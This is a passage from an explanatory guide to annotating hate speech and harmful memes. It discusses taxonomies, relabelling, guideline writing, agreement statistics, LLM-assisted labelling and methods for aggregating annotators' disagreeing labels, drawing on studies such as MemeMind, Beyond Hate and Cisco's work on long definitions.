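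For most projects, it makes sense to record overlapping labels and add a priority rule for when software needs a single label. For example, a rule that threats outrank insults would send the post with the slur to the team that handles threats, and the dataset would still record the racism.

### Splitting one label in two

Facebook's Hateful Memes dataset labels each meme only as hateful or not. *Beyond Hate* (Herrmann, Eder and colleagues, 2026) relabels 2,030 of these memes on two dimensions, incivility and intolerance. Incivility is a rude or dismissive tone, and intolerance is content that threatens pluralism, such as prejudice or calls for segregation.

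| | Tolerant | Intolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Civil | 50% | 6% |
| Uncivil | 13% | 31% |

The rental post is civil but intolerant. Few memes are both, but a classifier that relies on rude language would tend to miss the ones that are.

The old hateful label mostly measured intolerance, and it matched the intolerance label on 89% of the memes. Political intolerance was the main exception. Only 35% of the 63 politically intolerant memes had the hateful label, probably because Facebook's definition of hate doesn't protect people on the basis of their politics.

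Training models on both the old and new labels made them more accurate. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text, judged hatefulness correctly for 77% of memes when Herrmann and colleagues trained it on the old labels alone, and for 82% when they added the new ones. A second model, LLaVA, improved from 73% to 76%.

The paper puts more emphasis on a change in the kinds of mistakes Qwen made. The model missed 58% of hateful memes but 36% of intolerant ones, while false alarms rose from 4% to 9%. This is weaker evidence, since the model was answering a different question each time. Intolerance may be easier to recognise than whatever the original annotators called hateful.

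The finer labels also took skill to apply. Two experts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.77 for incivility and 0.78 for intolerance, but a trained non-expert's agreement with either expert was only 0.37 to 0.42. The experts had also discussed their disagreements and relabelled the disputed memes, which may have raised their scores.

Singhal and Joshi split hate speech differently, into seven intents and eight impacts. Three annotators labelled 3,296 posts and reached kappas of 0.74 for intent and 0.79 for impact. The guideline ties each intent to cues in the text, such as "Share this before they censor it" for "strategic incitement", and the annotators evidently learned to recognise the same cues. That would explain their surprisingly high agreement on intent, given how little a post reveals about its writer's motives, but it doesn't show that they identified those motives. The impact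 labels likewise describe harm that the wording might cause, since nobody measured the effects on readers.

The two dimensions also overlap. Posts labelled as threats and intimidation were often labelled as incitement to violence too, with a correlation of 0.63. It also isn't clear who the annotators were, because the paper describes them as mental health professionals in one place and as computer science undergraduates in another.

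Trained models scored a macro-F1 of 0.90 for intent and 0.83 for impact, but every post in the dataset was hateful, so the scores don't measure whether the split helps a classifier separate hateful posts from harmless ones. Four large language models given the definitions did much worse, scoring at most 0.64 for intent and 0.58 for impact, largely because they assigned more labels than the annotators had.

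The split between tone and content is the easier of the two schemes to justify for a moderation dataset, because tone and content are both visible in the post and the improvement was measured against the original label.

### Mapping old labels or starting again

Once a team has its categories, it can map existing labels onto them or relabel the posts. In *Improving Hate Speech Classification with Cross-Taxonomy Dataset Integration*, Fillies and Paschke (2025) tried mapping with two datasets. One records the type of hate and 29 target identities, while the other has ten labels for targets only. They arranged all the categories in a single hierarchy, so a post with a narrow label automatically gets the broader labels above it.

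They then trained a classifier on the first dataset and compared its predictions with the human labels in the second. Large mismatches showed where the mapping had failed.

| Label in the second dataset | What went wrong | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| People of colour | They had placed it beside "Black", and the classifier marked 88% of these posts "Black" | Moved "Black" underneath it, which raised the label's F1 from 0.03 to 0.94 |
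| LGBT+ | The first dataset separates sexuality from gender identity, and the classifier marked 82% of these posts "gay" | Left the mismatch unresolved |
| Other | It had no clear counterpart | Dropped it |
| Type of hate | The second dataset doesn't record it | Filled it in with the classifier's predictions |

After further training on the second dataset, the classifier's F1 on separate YouTube comments rose from 0.73 to 0.84, but its score on the first dataset fell from 0.89 to 0.82. The gain may not have come from the shared hierarchy, because the classifier was also trained on several thousand more posts. A fairer test would add the same posts with only a "hateful" label and check whether the score rose as much.

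Mapping old labels onto new categories takes little work and keeps the original annotators' judgements, but it can't split a broad label into narrower ones. If a meme is labelled only "hateful", nobody can tell whether it was violent or vulgar without looking at it again. Filling the gaps with predicted labels, as Fillies and Paschke did, can also pass one classifier's mistakes on to another trained on those labels.

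Negative labels are the riskiest to map to shared categories because they may rule out only one kind of harm. In MAMI, a dataset of 11,000 memes labelled for misogyny, a racist meme that doesn't mention women is correctly labelled "not misogynous". Mapping that label to "harmless" would train a classifier to treat racist memes as harmless.

Relabelling solves this because someone checks every item against the new definition. Zhang and colleagues did it on a small scale. Their first guideline didn't cover men insulted with slurs for women, so they added a rule, had annotators recheck earlier posts and kept the newest labels.

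Relabelling takes more work and loses whatever the first annotators knew. If the first annotators came from the place where a post was written and the new ones don't, the new labels may be more consistent but less accurate. Results published on the old labels also can't be compared directly with results on the new ones. A team should therefore keep the old labels in a separate column.

### MemeMind's five categories

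*MemeMind* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025; last revised August 2026) is probably the most ambitious relabelling project of this kind. It puts 43,223 English and Chinese memes from five datasets under a single scheme, in which a meme is harmful if it fits any of five categories.

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Discrimination | Prejudice or hostility towards people because of their race, gender, religion, nationality, physique, disability or membership of the LGBTQ+ community |
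| Offensive | Insults, belittling or malicious attacks on individuals or groups |
| Violence | Content that directly or indirectly encourages or depicts violent behaviour |
| Vulgar | Sexual implications, nudity, obscenity or crude language, including puns and gestures that suggest sex |
| Antagonism | Strong discontent or resentment towards people or society, expressed through aggressive satire, malicious sarcasm or harmful exaggeration |

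The 2025 version calls the last category "dissatisfaction", and the table follows that version's definition.

OpenAI's GPT-4o drafted the annotations. Each draft describes the meme and its hidden meanings, works through the categories and ends with a verdict of harmful or harmless. The models used for labelling agreed on 88.6% of the memes, or about 38,300. Experts then corrected 16% of these, about 6,100 memes.

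So even when the models agreed, experts changed roughly one annotation in six. Berlin and Swanda's method at Cisco, which looks for disagreement between models, would not have flagged any of these 6,100 memes. A team that uses such a method to choose items for human review should also have people check a random sample of the items on which its models agree.

Finally, five annotators labelled 1,000 memes and reached a kappa of 0.81, which is high for harm labels.

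### What the revision rates measure

The label revision rate is the share of a dataset's labels that change when a team relabels it under a new taxonomy. Gu and colleagues report very different rates for their five sources.

| Source | What it originally labelled | Revision rate |
|---|---|---|
| HarMeme | Harm in memes about US politics and COVID-19 | 36.54% |
| Hateful Memes | Hate speech | 36.23% |
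| MAMI | Misogyny | 25.30% |
| MET | Metaphor, sentiment and offensiveness, in English and Chinese memes | 7.47% |
| ToxiCN-MM | Harm in Chinese memes | 2.26% |

Gu and colleagues suggest that the rates are high where the original task was narrow. This is plausible for MAMI, since a violent meme that isn't misogynous would change from negative to harmful. It probably explains only part of the rate for Hateful Memes. Herrmann and colleagues found that counting every uncivil or intolerant meme in their sample as hateful, a much broader definition than Facebook's, would have changed only 19% of the labels. The rest of the 36% would have to come from other categories, such as depictions of violence, or from a cause other than the definition.

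Another possible explanation is that MemeMind's scheme is closer to the Chinese-language sources, so their labels needed less revision. This is inferred from the two datasets with Chinese memes having the lowest rates, and the paper does not report it as a finding. But ToxiCN-MM also covered harm in general, so its low rate would fit the narrow-task explanation too.

MET could help separate the two explanations because it contains memes in both languages under one original scheme. If the labels of its English memes changed much more often than those of its Chinese ones, the scheme probably does fit Chinese material better. If both rates were near 7%, the breadth of the original task would be the more likely cause. Gu and colleagues already have the data to check this.

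The relabelling procedure probably also affected the rates, because 2.26% is a suspiciously low share of labels to change. The random panels in *Multi3Hate* disagreed on about a fifth of memes. Those memes may have been more divisive than those in ToxiCN-MM, but new annotators would probably still change more than 2% of the labels by chance alone. The share was most likely this low because the relabelling started from the old labels and changed only those that looked wrong.

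In the 2025 version, a model relabelled every meme, the team kept each label that matched the original, and people reviewed the 4,081 conflicts, so at most 9% of the labels changed. The later version's rates imply that about 20% changed, assuming each source contributed in proportion to its size, even though the collection is the same size and the five categories are broadly similar. Changes in the definitions' wording may explain some of the increase, but the models and the review process also changed.

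Gu and colleagues also don't specify whether the revision rate covers only changes between harmful and harmless or includes changes of category. The rate doesn't show the direction of the changes either. A dataset in which 36% of labels changed from harmless to harmful had a narrow definition, while one with equal changes in both directions may just have had careless annotators.

A team that reports a revision rate should give the changes in each direction. It should also have the same annotators relabel a sample under the old definition, without seeing the old labels. If 20% of labels change under the old definition and 36% change under the new one, only about 16 percentage points can reasonably be attributed to the new definition.

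### How international the standard is

Gu and colleagues say their annotation follows "international standards" and the guidelines of mainstream platforms. The paper cites UNESCO's guidelines for platforms, the OECD's typology of risks to children and China's 2020 content provisions. The UNESCO and OECD documents can't have contributed much to the definitions, since neither gives annotators a test for vulgarity or discrimination.

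The Chinese provisions are a closer match, but they are one country's rules. Their list of negative content includes vulgarity, material that invites sexual associations and improper comments on disasters. MemeMind's vulgar category covers anything that "clearly evokes sexual associations". The 2025 version also treated any reference to a disaster, pandemic or historical tragedy as offensive, even a factual one. Applied literally, that rule would classify almost every COVID-19 meme in HarMeme as harmful. Later wording focuses more on insult and disrespect.

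The paper's successive versions also suggest that its categories came first and the official standards were added later as support. The 2025 version explains the categories as the result of comparing Chinese and English datasets and merging their classification schemes, without citing UNESCO, the OECD or the Chinese provisions. The later versions cite all three documents but keep the same basic structure.

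"Antagonism" is the hardest category to trace to an international standard. It apparently began as "dissatisfaction" in the 2025 version, and neither UNESCO nor the OECD has an equivalent. The category covers strong discontent with society expressed through aggressive satire, which describes a good deal of political humour. The UN's working definition of hate speech, by contrast, excludes attacks on states and public officials.

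The experts appear to apply the category with some restraint. One meme shows a woman with a black eye and the words "A man who has to mark his territory is a coward." MemeGuard, a model the team trained on MemeMind, classified it as offensive, violent and antagonistic. The experts labelled it harmless because it condemned domestic violence, and described it as constructive social criticism. The experts' reading is clearly better, but "constructive" will be much harder to apply to a meme that mocks a government.

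The kappa of 0.81 shows that five people applied the scheme in much the same way to 1,000 memes, but it doesn't show whether the standard works internationally. Gu and colleagues report only the annotators' gender and education, so readers can't tell whether any of them knew American politics well enough to judge HarMeme, or whether they all came from one country. Five people with similar backgrounds could agree this closely on memes that people elsewhere would label quite differently. American and Chinese annotators, for example, disagreed in this way about some of the memes in *Multi3Hate*.

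A proper test would give the same memes and written definitions to separate panels in several countries, then measure agreement between the panels. Until someone does that, MemeMind is better described as a bilingual dataset labelled consistently to its creators' own standard. It is still useful, especially to a team with a similar policy.

### Whether low recall means a weak model

Recall is the share of harmful items that a model finds. On MemeMind, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a recall of only 57%. The far smaller MemeGuard reached 85% in tests reported in an earlier version of the paper. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that general models are bad at understanding memes.

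But Herrmann and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, caught 83% of hateful memes in their sample without special training, though it also flagged 22% of the memes that weren't hateful. GPT-5.5 is unlikely to be that much worse at interpreting memes. More likely, much of the gap arises because GPT-5.5 applies a narrower definition of harm than the one used in MemeMind, while MemeGuard learned MemeMind's standard from thousands of examples.

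One of the Chinese memes shows how a difference in standards could lower recall. It pairs the caption "How to correctly grab a man's heart" with a picture of hands in a suggestive position. The experts labelled it harmful because it hints at sex. A model could interpret the joke correctly but be marked wrong because it classified mild innuendo as harmless.

Definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. MemeGuard also got this meme wrong because it misread the gesture, which its explanation described as affectionate hand-holding. MemeGuard also seems to have learned more than MemeMind's own rules, because on PrideMM, a separate dataset of memes about LGBTQ+ people, it did about as well as methods trained directly on PrideMM.

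A team can separate the two kinds of error by asking a model to explain what a meme implies before it gives a verdict. If the explanation matches the experts' but the verdict doesn't, the model is applying a different standard, and clearer definitions in the prompt may fix that. If the explanation misses the innuendo, better definitions won't help. The team can also score a model on the Hateful Memes portion once against Facebook's labels and once against MemeMind's. The memes and the model's answers would be the same both times, so any difference in recall would come from the labels.

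## Writing the instructions and running the labelling, with people and with language models

After choosing its questions and categories, a team has to write them down so that every annotator applies them the same way. A short definition isn't enough, and much of current practice goes back to two small experiments that showed why.

### What a written definition does to people's labels

In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017) showed 56 people 20 German tweets from the refugee debate. Twenty-five saw Twitter's rule against hateful conduct at the start and again above every tweet, and the other 31 saw no definition. Everyone judged whether each tweet was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was.

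Agreement was very low, with alphas between 0.18 and 0.29, and showing people Twitter's rule didn't consistently improve it, but it did affect what they wanted to ban. Those who saw the rule would have banned 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% for the others, and they gave different answers to the hate speech and ban questions in only 18 of 500 cases. They seem to have accepted that Twitter should remove hate speech while still disagreeing about which tweets were hate speech. The rule prohibited attacks on people because of characteristics such as ethnicity, but it didn't explain how to tell whether "the refugees will live off our money" is an attack. The researchers also struggled to agree, with an alpha of 0.38 when they labelled 541 tweets in pairs.

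Ross and colleagues concluded that annotators need much more detailed instructions. Röttger and colleagues later tested this while comparing prescriptive with descriptive annotation. They randomly divided 60 crowd workers in Britain into three groups of 20, which all labelled the same 200 tweets.

| What the group received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
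| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The one-sentence definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions. The first two groups tended to disagree about the same posts, so people with the short definition were probably still giving their own views. Rare labels don't explain the third group's higher kappa, since judging by the figures, all three groups gave the more common answer roughly four fifths of the time.

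The experiment used one guideline and tweets on which the original annotators had split two to one, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary posts. It also measured consistency, not the quality of the rules. Still, the gap is very large, and later teams have built on the experiment. For *ParsHate*, for example, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) explicitly chose prescriptive annotation for 10,000 Persian tweets and gave their annotators about five pages of instructions.

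### From a draft to finished labels

A team usually can't write a good guideline in one attempt, because it doesn't yet know which posts will cause trouble. A sensible procedure has eight steps:

1. Draft the definitions, the questions and a few examples on each side of every boundary.
2. Pilot the draft by having several annotators label the same few hundred posts without conferring.
3. Measure agreement for each category and question separately, because a good overall score can hide one bad category.
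4. Discuss the disputed posts, and separate slips from gaps in the guideline.
5. Revise the guideline, adding a rule and an example for each gap, then repeat the pilot on new posts.
6. Train the annotators on the revised version and test them on posts with settled answers.
7. Label the main batch, giving some posts to several annotators so that falling agreement shows up early.
8. Adjudicate the remaining disputes and add each ruling to the guideline.

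A ruling made late in the labelling may contradict labels from the first week, so the team should number each version of the instructions and recheck the posts that a change affects.

Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty (2026) describe a pilot of this kind in *Counter with Evidence!*. They were building a dataset of 4,784 hateful posts to help models write replies, and wanted to sort the posts by type of hate. Six annotators first labelled 500 posts independently, using five types: misinformation, stereotypes, conspiracy theories, dehumanising language and hatred without any factual claim.

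They disagreed substantially, including over where harsh criticism becomes dehumanising and how to separate stereotypes from misinformation. After discussing the disputed posts, they wrote rules. Under these rules, a claim that a group is lazy is a stereotype, but a false claim that 90% of the group is unemployed is misinformation, because someone can check the number.

Each post could have only one type, so the team also ranked the types by priority. Explicit dehumanising language came first, followed by conspiracy theories, misinformation, stereotypes and finally hatred without a factual claim. A post that calls refugees parasites and invents a crime statistic would therefore be labelled as dehumanising.

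By the end of the pilot, agreement on the 500 posts was above 0.9, which isn't surprising because the annotators had just discussed their disagreements about those posts. Agreement in the main phase, which averaged about 0.915, is better evidence that the rules worked. Nath and colleagues call this figure a kappa in one place and give it as a percentage in another. It is probably raw agreement, because every score they list is a multiple of 0.002, as raw agreement on 500 posts would be. If so, the kappa would be about 0.89 given how common each type is, which is still very high.

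However, they don't give the agreement score from before the discussion, so we can't tell how much the rules helped. All six annotators also had backgrounds in language technology and had worked out the rules together, so outside annotators given only the written rules might agree less.

A pilot can also show that the team is asking the wrong question. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) looked for hostility towards immigrants in German TikTok comments. Their first pilot asked annotators for a single overall judgement, and agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa was 0.175). They replaced this with two questions: whether the comment refers to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrays these groups negatively. They counted a comment as hostile only if both answers were yes.

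In the next pilot, alpha for the combined label was 0.49, a big improvement even though scores from different rounds and measures are only roughly comparable. Across the pilot and the main round, annotators agreed more on the first question (alpha of 0.57 to 0.59) than on the second (0.43 to 0.49). The second question covers hostility, stereotypes, talk of deportation and blame for social problems, so a team that wanted higher agreement could try splitting it again.

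Hakimi and colleagues recruited eight German speakers and kept six after a test on 50 comments. In the main round, three people labelled each of 950 comments, and one person labelled each of the other 3,800. Single labels are cheaper, but there are no other labels to correct a mistake. The team therefore used the comments with several labels to test classifiers and those with one label to train them.

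A subject expert also labelled 120 of the test comments without seeing the earlier answers. The expert agreed with the annotators' majority label on 88% of them, and on 96% of those where the annotators had been unanimous. This kind of check takes little work and is worth copying.

### Settling the last disputes

Some disagreements remain even with a good guideline. Bokaei and colleagues ran a pilot on 250 tweets, mainly to work out how to label implicit hate, and identified three forms: cultural or historical references, sarcasm or figurative language, and other indirect methods. Three native Persian speakers then labelled all 10,000 tweets. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful but 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit.

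Among the implicit forms, annotators agreed least on cultural and historical references (kappa = 0.43). Each had lived in Iran for more than twenty years, but they didn't always recognise the same political allusions.

A majority vote settled most disputes, but 16% of the tweets with implicit hate and 6% of those with explicit hate needed more work. The team first allowed several labels when a tweet used more than one indirect method. The annotators then discussed the rest, using the guideline and examples from the pilot. If they still couldn't agree, the team kept the majority label.

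A majority vote is a poor way to settle disputes about allusions, because two people who missed a reference can outvote the one who recognised it. It would be better to ask whoever flagged the tweet to explain the reference before anyone votes. If the explanation changes the others' minds, they had disagreed because they didn't know the reference. If they understand it but still don't think the tweet is hateful, the guideline needs a rule for such cases.

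### Definitions that run to hundreds of lines

If every dispute adds a rule, the guideline keeps growing. Berlin and Swanda argue that a definition detailed enough to settle most cases is too long for people to keep in mind, and that language models should apply it instead. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products, so they have a commercial interest in automated labelling. They also haven't published their full definitions, which contain harmful examples, so outsiders can't repeat their tests exactly.

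They write a separate document for each category and call it a constitution. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long. Under it, a conversation is harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. The rest of the document lists what counts towards each of these elements, separates harassment from neighbouring categories, works through examples and records rulings on difficult cases.

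Each conversation gets two labels per category. "Intent" records whether someone tried to cause or obtain harm, and "content" records whether harmful material appeared. A user who asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the chatbot refuses. A user who asks for a summary of an abusive forum thread may receive harmful content without intending any harm.

To see how much definitions matter, Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from the safety benchmark HarmBench under six definitions. Four came from published lists of harms: OpenAI's, Llama Guard 3's, AILuminate's and AEGIS's. The other two were Cisco's own, one a single paragraph and the other a full document.

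For non-violent crime, pairs of definitions led to different labels on 209 to 587 of every 1,000 conversations. The category can include anything from copying films to making drugs, and a one-paragraph definition can't settle every case. For hate speech, the labels differed on only 3 to 20 of every 1,000.

The evidence doesn't support Berlin and Swanda's view that hate speech has clear boundaries that fit into a sentence. HarmBench has no hate speech category, and most of its conversations are obviously not hate speech under any definition. The range of 3 to 20 per 1,000 means one to eight conversations. The same definitions could easily lead to different labels on borderline posts. Cisco's paragraph includes calls for exclusion, so it would cover the post about not renting to an ethnic group. Llama Guard 3's definition covers content that demeans or dehumanises people, and the rental post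 arguably does neither.

### People and models reading the same document

Berlin and Swanda then compared three human annotators with three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). All six worked from the full documents. The table shows how often each trio was not unanimous on intent, with the approximate number of conversations in brackets.

| Category | Three people, per 1,000 | Three models, per 1,000 |
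|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 301 (118) | 84 (33) |
| Harassment | 43 (17) | 38 (15) |
| Hate speech | 23 (9) | 14 (5) |

Only the gap for non-violent crime is large, and one rule may explain most of it. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four people in the study didn't flag "How can I download a copyrighted movie for free?" Berlin and Swanda mention 100 similar cases. If people split the same way on most of those, a single reminder during training could have removed most of the gap. A pilot would probably have revealed the problem.

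The models followed the written rule more faithfully, which is what a team wants from prescriptive annotation. Berlin and Swanda accept that better training would probably reduce some of the human mistakes, but they point out that their definitions change often and that retraining everyone each time is expensive, whereas a model can be given the new version.

They also tested the long documents on real ChatGPT conversations, using 1,200 for each category and weighting the results to match ordinary traffic. Replacing a one-paragraph definition with the full document reduced disagreement between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 about harassing content from 47 to 1.5 in every 1,000 conversations, and about hateful content from 12 to 1.9. The largest improvement was 57-fold, for a smaller model's labels of harassing intent.

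These reductions are probably real but somewhat overstated. The full document excludes many cases that the paragraph covers, such as abuse of fictional characters, and it requires every element of harassment to be unambiguously present before a model flags it. Models that flag fewer items have fewer opportunities to disagree, so a chance-corrected score would better measure the improvement.

### Repairing a definition with disagreements

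The long documents came from repeatedly rewriting a definition wherever models from different companies disagreed, much as a team does after a pilot with human annotators. In each round, the models labelled a few hundred conversations. An AI system traced each disagreement to a section of the document and drafted a change. A person accepted, edited or rejected the change, and the models labelled the same conversations again to check that it had resolved the disagreement without causing new ones. One change specified that quoting a threat in order to report it doesn't count as harassing content.

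Three of the strongest models still produced 191 disagreements on the ChatGPT conversations, counting intent and content separately. Berlin and Swanda read a random sample and found that most were ambiguous. Typically, each model cited a real but different provision. More than 30 cases involved role-play aimed at real people, and more than 20 involved slurs in what might have been an educational discussion. In at least 15, the chatbot had abused the user and the document didn't specify whether the user counted as a target.

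New rules could settle many of these, but others depend on how suspicious a reader should be. One user asked how to build a botnet (a network of remotely controlled computers) on their own machines "for learning" and how to make it undetectable. Opus 4.6 treated the request as educational, while the five other models tested treated it as an attempt at crime. The documents set a "high" or "moderate" level of caution to guide such decisions, but models interpret those words differently, much as people do with "demeaning".

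Models can agree on a wrong label, so looking only at their disagreements doesn't reveal every problem. MemeMind's experts corrected labels that models had agreed on. Cisco's first harassment document required sustained targeting and excluded political criticism of public figures. Labelling with this document missed 65% of the harassment identified by the human labels on HarmBench. Of the 26 missed conversations, 17 were requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. All four annotators had labelled 23 of the 26 as harassment. Models that followed the document perfectly would all have left the missed conversations unflagged. A later version of the document missed 48% of the harassment.

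### What models do without a detailed definition

Models vary much more when nobody gives them a definition. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial English sentences. The sentences combined the same insults and calls for harm with the names of 125 groups, so that any difference between groups came from the system, not the wording of the attack.

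On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service, out of a maximum of 1. That gap is hard to interpret because companies use different scales, and a platform can adjust the score at which it removes a post. Differences within each system are more informative. OpenAI's moderation service gave the same attacks an average of 0.81 when they targeted Christians and 0.42 when they targeted "woke people", while Perspective's averages were 0.59 and 0.51. OpenAI's service apparently distinguished much more sharply than Perspective between a religion and a political outlook, and no single adjustment to the removal score could make the two systems match.

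They also scored friendly sentences containing slurs differently, such as "All [slur] are great people." For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average scores were between 0.86 and nearly 1, and those of OpenAI's service were between 0.02 and 0.14. Claude treated the slur as harmful in itself, while OpenAI's service gave more weight to the positive sentiment. Either rule is defensible, but a team should choose one deliberately rather than default to its supplier's.

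These systems date from 2025 or earlier, and Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave them no definition, so their results don't contradict those of Berlin and Swanda. A detailed document can override much of a model's default behaviour, but the model falls back on its defaults in cases the document doesn't cover.

The way a team asks its question also affects how many comments are labelled hostile. Hakimi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label 25,974 TikTok comments. It called 21.8% of them hostile when it answered the two questions separately and 30.2% when it gave one overall judgement. An open model, Qwen3.5, called 30.6% hostile even with the two questions. The team's human annotators called 21.7% of the test comments hostile, but this isn't directly comparable with GPT-5.2's 21.8% because the test comments came from a sample with extra comments that a model had already marked as hostile. People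 would probably have flagged fewer in the full set.

The labels were still useful for training. Labelling the whole set with GPT-5.2 cost $28, while having people label 5,000 comments cost $416. Classifiers trained on 24,774 of the model's labels did better on the human-labelled test than classifiers trained on 3,800 human labels, as long as the model had answered two questions. Many slightly worse labels can therefore train a better classifier than a few good ones. The team could establish this only because it had human labels to test against.

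### Shared defaults and why agreement isn't enough

Models from different companies can also share a bias. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on texts that varied cues to identity, such as people's names. Eighteen rated texts containing names associated with Black people as more aggressive. With Asian names, 17 rated the people as more intelligent and 18 rated them as less confident. Used as a panel, these models would have largely agreed with one another, so a majority vote would have reproduced the stereotypes.

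Many of these defaults seem to be Western. Chance and colleagues cite research showing that datasets and models disproportionately reflect the views of white, Western, college-educated annotators. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4 matched American labels better than Singaporean ones. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 models on hate speech in Bangla and found widespread bias, confusion between labels and sensitivity to small changes in the instructions.

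Models can also share gaps in knowledge. Bokaei and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 on their Persian tweets. Both had an F1 of about 0.84 on explicit hate and below 0.1 on implicit hate. Both missed a tweet mocking people who had hugged "Chávez's mother", a reference to a religious controversy in Iran after President Ahmadinejad embraced her at Hugo Chávez's funeral. Their similar mistakes are unsurprising because they learned from the same labelled tweets, but models used as annotators also tend to learn from much of the same online text.

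Agreement between models is therefore evidence that a definition is clear, but it can't show that the definition is right. Suppose a guideline says that a call to exclude a group is hate speech only if it contains a slur. This rule is easy to apply, so every competent model would label the rental post harmless, but the people who can't find a flat would have good reason to object. Choosing such a rule is a decision about values, and the team has to justify it to the people it affects.

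Agreement between models is imperfect evidence that a guideline is clear, since the models may share a tendency that has nothing to do with the guideline. A team can test for this by reversing one rule in a copy of the guideline and having the models relabel the relevant posts. If the labels change, the models are probably following the guideline. Otherwise, they are relying on something else, and their agreement tells the team little about whether the guideline is clear.

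For a large project, it makes sense to use models to look for gaps in the guideline and to label most of the training data. People, including some from the communities the posts discuss, should decide the disputed rules and label the test set.

### Signs that the labelling is going wrong

One warning sign is that people or models label a post by its alarming words. In 93% of the disagreements between GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, and Opus 4.6, Nano was the one that flagged the conversation. It treated fictional characters as real targets and discussions of stereotypes as hate speech. Larger models and people do this too. GPT-5.4 flagged a player's nickname for a video game monster because it contained part of a slur. Two of Cisco's four annotators labelled a request for a convincing bomb threat as harassment, though the threat had no identifiable target. A team can check for this by including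 test posts that are harmless but contain alarming words, and others that are polite but break the rules.

Another mistake is that annotators choose one category when several apply. A request for an anonymous note insulting a Jewish classmate with racial slurs is both hate speech and harassment, but two of the four annotators didn't mark it as harassment. They had probably labelled it as hate speech without considering the other categories. The models avoided this mistake because they judged each category in a separate request. People can do the same if the form asks a yes-or-no question about every category. If almost every post in a dataset has exactly one label even though the guideline allows several, the team should check whether annotators are treating the categories as alternatives.

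The hardest problem to notice is a list of exceptions too long for annotators to remember, because they keep working at the same speed but rely on their general impression of the category. A team can check by asking annotators to name the rule behind each label in a sample. If they often can't, the team should remove rules that no post has needed, divide the work so that each person handles fewer categories, or give the task to a model. But Berlin and Swanda acknowledge that current models may not apply a growing list of exceptions faithfully, and that the same model can label a borderline conversation differently on a second attempt.

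Sometimes annotators remember a rule but don't accept it. Berlin and Swanda suspect that the people who ignored the rule on piracy didn't consider piracy a real crime. Shortening the instructions wouldn't change their minds, so the team would have to explain why the rule exists or reconsider whether to keep it.

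## Combining disagreeing labels and testing the result

Annotators will disagree about some posts even under a good guideline, and the team has to turn their answers into training labels for a classifier. Suppose five annotators in each of two countries label the post about not renting to a group, and six of the ten call it hateful.

| | Hateful | Not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Country A | 4 | 1 |
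| Country B | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 6 | 4 |

The five methods below all start from these ten answers, but they don't all lead to the same decision.

### Majority vote and soft labels

A majority vote makes "hateful" the gold label and discards the other four answers. The outcome depends partly on where the team hired its annotators. If one annotator came from country A and nine from country B, and each country's annotators answered in the same proportions as before, the expected number of "hateful" votes would be about 4.4, so the label would probably be "not hateful".

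Majority labels can also contradict each other even when every annotator is consistent. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, give the example of two sentences that contain the same phrase. If most of the people who label the first sentence find the phrase offensive and most of those who label the second don't, the majority labels will conflict.

A soft label would record the rental post as 60% hateful, and the team would train the classifier to predict that figure. The percentage distinguishes a narrow majority from a unanimous one. But it would also be 60% if three people in each country had called the post hateful, or if all five in country A and one in country B had. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) object that a team making decisions usually needs to know who disagrees and why, as well as how many. The team also has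 to choose a cut-off for removal, because a platform either removes a post or leaves it up.

### A separate prediction for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict each annotator's answer. The model's main layers, which turn a post into numbers, learn from everyone's labels. Each annotator has a separate output layer, which learns only from that person's labels. For a new post like the rental one, the model would make ten predictions. The team could take the majority of all ten, or use each country's five predictions for decisions in that country. In the second case, the post would come down in country A and stay up in country B.

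The researchers tested the method on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, using labels from 18 annotators. A classifier trained on majority labels predicted the majority label with an F1 of 0.573. Taking the majority of the separate predictions raised this to 0.595, and training took only about two minutes longer.

The separate predictions also help identify posts that people are likely to dispute. The researchers measured how much the predictions for each post varied, on a scale from 0 (all the same) to 0.25 (evenly split). The average was 0.049 when the model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it didn't. A platform could therefore send posts with divided predictions to a human moderator.

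The method needs many labels from each person. In a dataset of Reddit comments labelled for emotions, 29 of the 82 annotators had labelled fewer than 1,000 training comments, and the method did worse than ordinary training on four of six emotions. Without those annotators, it did better on four of the six, though the differences were small. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) compromises by grouping annotators who tend to agree. This may suit crowdsourcing projects better, because a group provides more labels to learn from than any one member.

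### A chosen jury

Gordon and colleagues also predict every annotator's answer, but they let the team decide whose answers count. The team specifies a jury, for example by reserving four of twelve seats for members of the group a post is about. The software fills the seats at random with annotators who fit the description, predicts their votes, and repeats this for many other juries. The median jury's decision becomes the verdict, and the share of juries that disagree shows how uncertain the verdict is.

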